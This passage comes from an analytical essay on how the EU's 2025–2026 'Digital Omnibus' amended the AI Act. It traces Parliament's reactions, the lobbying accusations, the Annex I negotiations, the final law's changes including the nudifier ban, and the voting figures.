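Five Renew MEPs, including the group's chair, Valérie Hayer, followed a day later. Their main concern was data protection, but they also asked the Commission not to weaken oversight of the riskiest AI systems. Stieffatre reports in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* that the Greens/EFA group accused the Commission of going "well beyond technical simplifications". Leïla Chaibi, a French MEP from The Left, planned a written question about the influence of US technology lobbies on the package. About thirty MEPs from The Left, the Greens/EFA and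 the Socialists were to co-sign it.

The Greens/EFA also offered an alternative. In the group's press release of 18 November, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak argued that real simplification meant clearer guidance, helpdesks and consistent enforcement, with a single agency responsible for the largest companies. None of this required amending the AI Act's existing duties, but guidance alone wouldn't have given companies the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

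Her German colleague Alexandra Geese objected to the 16-month delay and to lighter rules for smaller companies. In *Why this was a good AND bad week for digital sovereignty*, Geese (2025) wrote, "The harm caused by AI systems does not depend on size." A hiring tool from a company with 20 employees can reject as many applicants as one from a multinational. Virkkunen's argument about small companies concerned the cost of compliance, so the two arguments could both be right.

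The EPP, Virkkunen's political family and the largest group with 188 members, welcomed the package and urged Parliament to pass it quickly. "Every euro spent ticking a box is a euro not spent on innovation," EPP MEP Eva Maydell said in the group's *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025).

After the Commission published the package, the Socialists, the Greens/EFA and The Left planned to reject it, while Renew was divided. Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* raised the possibility that the EPP would pass it with the far right, as it had with a law on companies' responsibility for their supply chains. This probably gave the critics a reason to negotiate, because if they refused, the EPP might have written the law with parties that wanted to cut more.

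### The debate of 25 November and the committee hearings

When Virkkunen presented the package to the full Parliament, MEPs from the EPP, Renew and the conservative ECR group supported simplification. Socialists warned that reopening recent laws without an impact assessment could weaken data protection and signal a turn to deregulation under US pressure, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 8 December 2025* (2025).

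Virkkunen had said in her opening speech that the package came from "broad engagement" with European businesses, civil society and others. "We are doing this package for Europe," she told MEPs, according to the Partei des Fortschritts copy. In her closing reply she said the package struck the right balance between practical action and safeguards, but she didn't address the missing impact assessment or the charge of US pressure. She called the package "the first set of urgent measures" and said it was "not the last step" in simplification. This probably did not reassure MEPs who feared that the Commission had begun to dismantle its digital rules.

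On 3 December Virkkunen took the package to Parliament's industry committee, as Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification 'omnibus'* reports. Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission department for digital policy, presented it to the internal market committee the same day. The Socialists there raised concerns about how the Act would classify risk, while the ECR wanted deeper cuts.

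Brando Benifei, who co-chairs Parliament's working group on the AI Act, also briefed the internal market committee that day. He reported that the AI Office had named three main problems: missing standards, overlaps between EU laws and a lack of resources at national authorities. More time could help with standards and resources, but it would not remove the overlaps, which later became the hardest issue in the negotiations.

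### Whether the proposals followed US technology companies

The lobbying charge became more specific on 26 January 2026, at a hearing of Parliament's civil liberties committee. Michael McNamara, an Irish Renew MEP and one of the two lead negotiators on the AI bill, found it astonishing that the Commission's drafts "reproduce proposals from the major Big Tech companies article by article", according to Ermert, in *Digital "Omnibus": European Parliament brakes Commission plans for data and AI*. He also questioned whether some governments had requested a delay because of those companies' demands rather than practical difficulties with enforcement. Andrews, in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, quotes him asking whether EU regulation would now stand only until powerful lobbies or foreign governments objected.

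Closely matching text would be good evidence of influence, but neither Ermert nor Andrews gives an example of an article that matched. Large technology companies did want changes, and CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon, called for a "more ambitious, all-encompassing review". But the fact that the companies liked the direction of the package doesn't establish that they caused it.

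European pressure is at least as good an explanation for the delay. The leaders of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, longer than the Commission proposed, and France and Germany had jointly backed a one-year postponement of some obligations. The delay covered high-risk systems, such as those sold to employers, banks and hospitals. The bill did not postpone the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and affect the largest US developers more directly.

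Much of the charge that the proposals were a gift to US and Chinese companies concerned the other bill, which proposed changes to data protection law. Geese's main example was that bill's plan to make it easier to train AI on Europeans' personal data. In the AI bill, ending the registration of exempt systems would have saved a company about €100, too little to matter much to Google, although some companies might have preferred to stay off a public list.

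The charge that the US government pressured the Commission is harder to test. Agence Europe reported that the Greens/EFA accused the Commission of appearing to give in to President Trump's government and to technology lobbyists, and that Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the original AI Act, said "no one is fooled over the transatlantic origin" of the attempts to weaken EU digital law. Neither statement is direct evidence of how the Commission reached its decision.

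At the January hearing, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Socialist, said there "has to be a record" of the thinking that led the Commission to revise laws not yet fully in effect, and asked to see such evidence. Nikolay answered that the Commission had consulted for months and listened to European businesses, and that the Draghi report had been a driving force. She also said that ignoring the missing standards would mean applying the Act "without legal certainty". Her answer did not supply the internal record he had asked for. The reasons she gave for a delay are plausible, and the standards were late, but those reasons are a weaker explanation for the changes to AI literacy and registration, which did not depend on standards.

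### The negotiations

The Commission could have proposed the delay separately. Caroli writes in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that a short bill changing only the dates might have passed in a couple of months. By combining the delay with the other amendments, the Commission put Parliament and the Council under pressure to agree on everything before 2 August 2026. If they failed, the original rules would apply, perhaps for only a few months before a late agreement suspended them. In January, Axel Voss, a German EPP member, urged his colleagues not to let the Act's timetable rush them.

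Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. MEPs replaced the movable start date with fixed ones "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council also wanted to postpone the main obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, so the length of the delay was no longer the main point of dispute.

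Neither institution closed the gap for systems launched during the delay. In April, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside the rules permanently.

Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over Annex I, the AI Act's list of product safety laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For products covered by Section B, such as aircraft, the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into the product's own safety law.

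Parliament wanted to move everything in Section A to Section B. Manufacturers would then have had one set of rules to follow, but protection would have depended on the EU updating each product law. Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the countries that opposed this, according to Agence Europe's *'AI omnibus'*. "Spain is in favour of simplification, but not deregulation," said the country's digital minister, Óscar López. Germany wanted to move only the industrial legislation. On the move to Section B, Parliament wanted to loosen the Act more than many governments did.

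Virkkunen, who led the Commission's delegation, said on 5 May that she was "very confident" of a deal. The negotiators reached one in the early hours of 7 May, after nine hours of talks.

### How the law differs from the proposal

| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the Annex III rules | 6 months after a Commission decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
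| Start of the Annex I rules | 12 months after a Commission decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | The Commission and member states encourage companies to train staff | Companies must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Registration of exempt Annex III systems | Abolished | Kept, with less information to enter |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
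| Machinery | AI Act requirements apply directly | Corresponding requirements to apply through machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| "Nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The law is stricter than the proposal on literacy, registration and marking. The main exception is machinery, which negotiators moved to Section B while leaving the other products where they were. The Commission must now write requirements into machinery law that give the same level of protection as the AI Act. These would cover, for example, a factory robot that uses AI to stop when a person comes near. If the Commission finishes late, as it did with its guidelines on high-risk systems, the robot will not be subject to the AI Act's requirements under either law.

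For the other products in Section A, the Commission can switch off individual AI Act requirements where the law covering the product protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and either Parliament or the Council can block its decision. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". AI that only shortens waiting times for a lift will no longer count as one, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

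The nudifier ban arose from a scandal in which users of Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, created sexualised images of women and children. Virkkunen told Parliament on 20 January 2026 that the EU already had "a very strong legal toolbox", but that the Commission would consider whether the AI Act needed an explicit ban.

The ban prohibits providers from selling a system intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore also be illegal if its provider fails to add those safeguards. People and companies using a system break the ban only if they use it to make such images. For images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

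The law also requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems start, on how to monitor systems after sale. Under a recital, the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are ready in time, but the start dates no longer depend on those measures.

### Why critics accepted the law and others abstained

The table shows three of Parliament's votes on the bill in 2026. The committee figures come from Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

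| Vote | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating position, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Committees on the final deal, 2 June | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| Full Parliament on the final deal, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The March majority was far too large to have come from the EPP and the right alone. The Socialists have well over 100 members, so most of them must have supported a position that included the delay they had opposed in November.

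They had several reasons to change course. The standards were still missing, and without the bill, the high-risk rules would have taken effect within months. The changes to data protection law, which had drawn the fiercest criticism, were in a separate bill that MEPs could still oppose. Parliament had also restored some of the safeguards that the Commission wanted to remove. McNamara, who in January had accused the Commission of copying Big Tech, defended the result in June. He said in Parliament's press release on the final vote that the law extended deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture", and that he was proud Parliament had fought for the nudifier ban.

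Support fell from 89% of those voting in March to 65% in June, almost entirely because more MEPs abstained. The ECR abstained because it thought the law simplified too little, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Renew and two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, also wanted more simplification. The Greens/EFA and The Left objected to reopening the Act at all, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the nudifier ban.

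Before the final vote, the Patriots asked Parliament to reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Only 57 MEPs then voted against the law, so at least 78 who had backed rejection did not vote against it. Abstaining made sense for an MEP who wanted fewer rules, because the stricter original timetable would have applied from 2 August if the law had failed.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies had therefore spent most of the preceding eight months unsure whether that deadline would hold, a real drawback of a process meant to give them legal certainty.

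### Reactions and the review of EU digital law

Virkkunen presented the May deal as good for both companies and the public. In the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), she said it would "make it easier to innovate without lowering the bar on safety" and that the Commission was making sure the tools companies needed were ready. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to water-down AI rules but bans deepfake nude apps* reported accusations that the EU had given in to Big Tech.

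Other critics thought the law changed too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026) that the Act still demanded too much of high-risk systems. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time". She is largely right about the core requirements. A company selling credit-scoring software will still have to manage risks, check its data and provide for human oversight, only later. But "cosmetic" understates the effect on machinery makers, and on companies whose systems could remain exempt because they launched them during the delay. Industry also still does not have the broader overhaul it wanted, a wish CCIA Europe had expressed in November 2025.

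That overhaul could come through the digital fitness check. For this check, the Commission asked companies and others to identify conflicts between EU rules, particularly those on data, online services and cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeking views*. Virkkunen said the responses would help decide how to simplify the digital rulebook further.

The results should arrive in early 2027, months before the Annex III rules start, and Parliament and the Council could still amend the new dates as they did the original ones. A company deciding now whether to spend money on compliance has to consider that possibility, especially if the remaining standards are late again.
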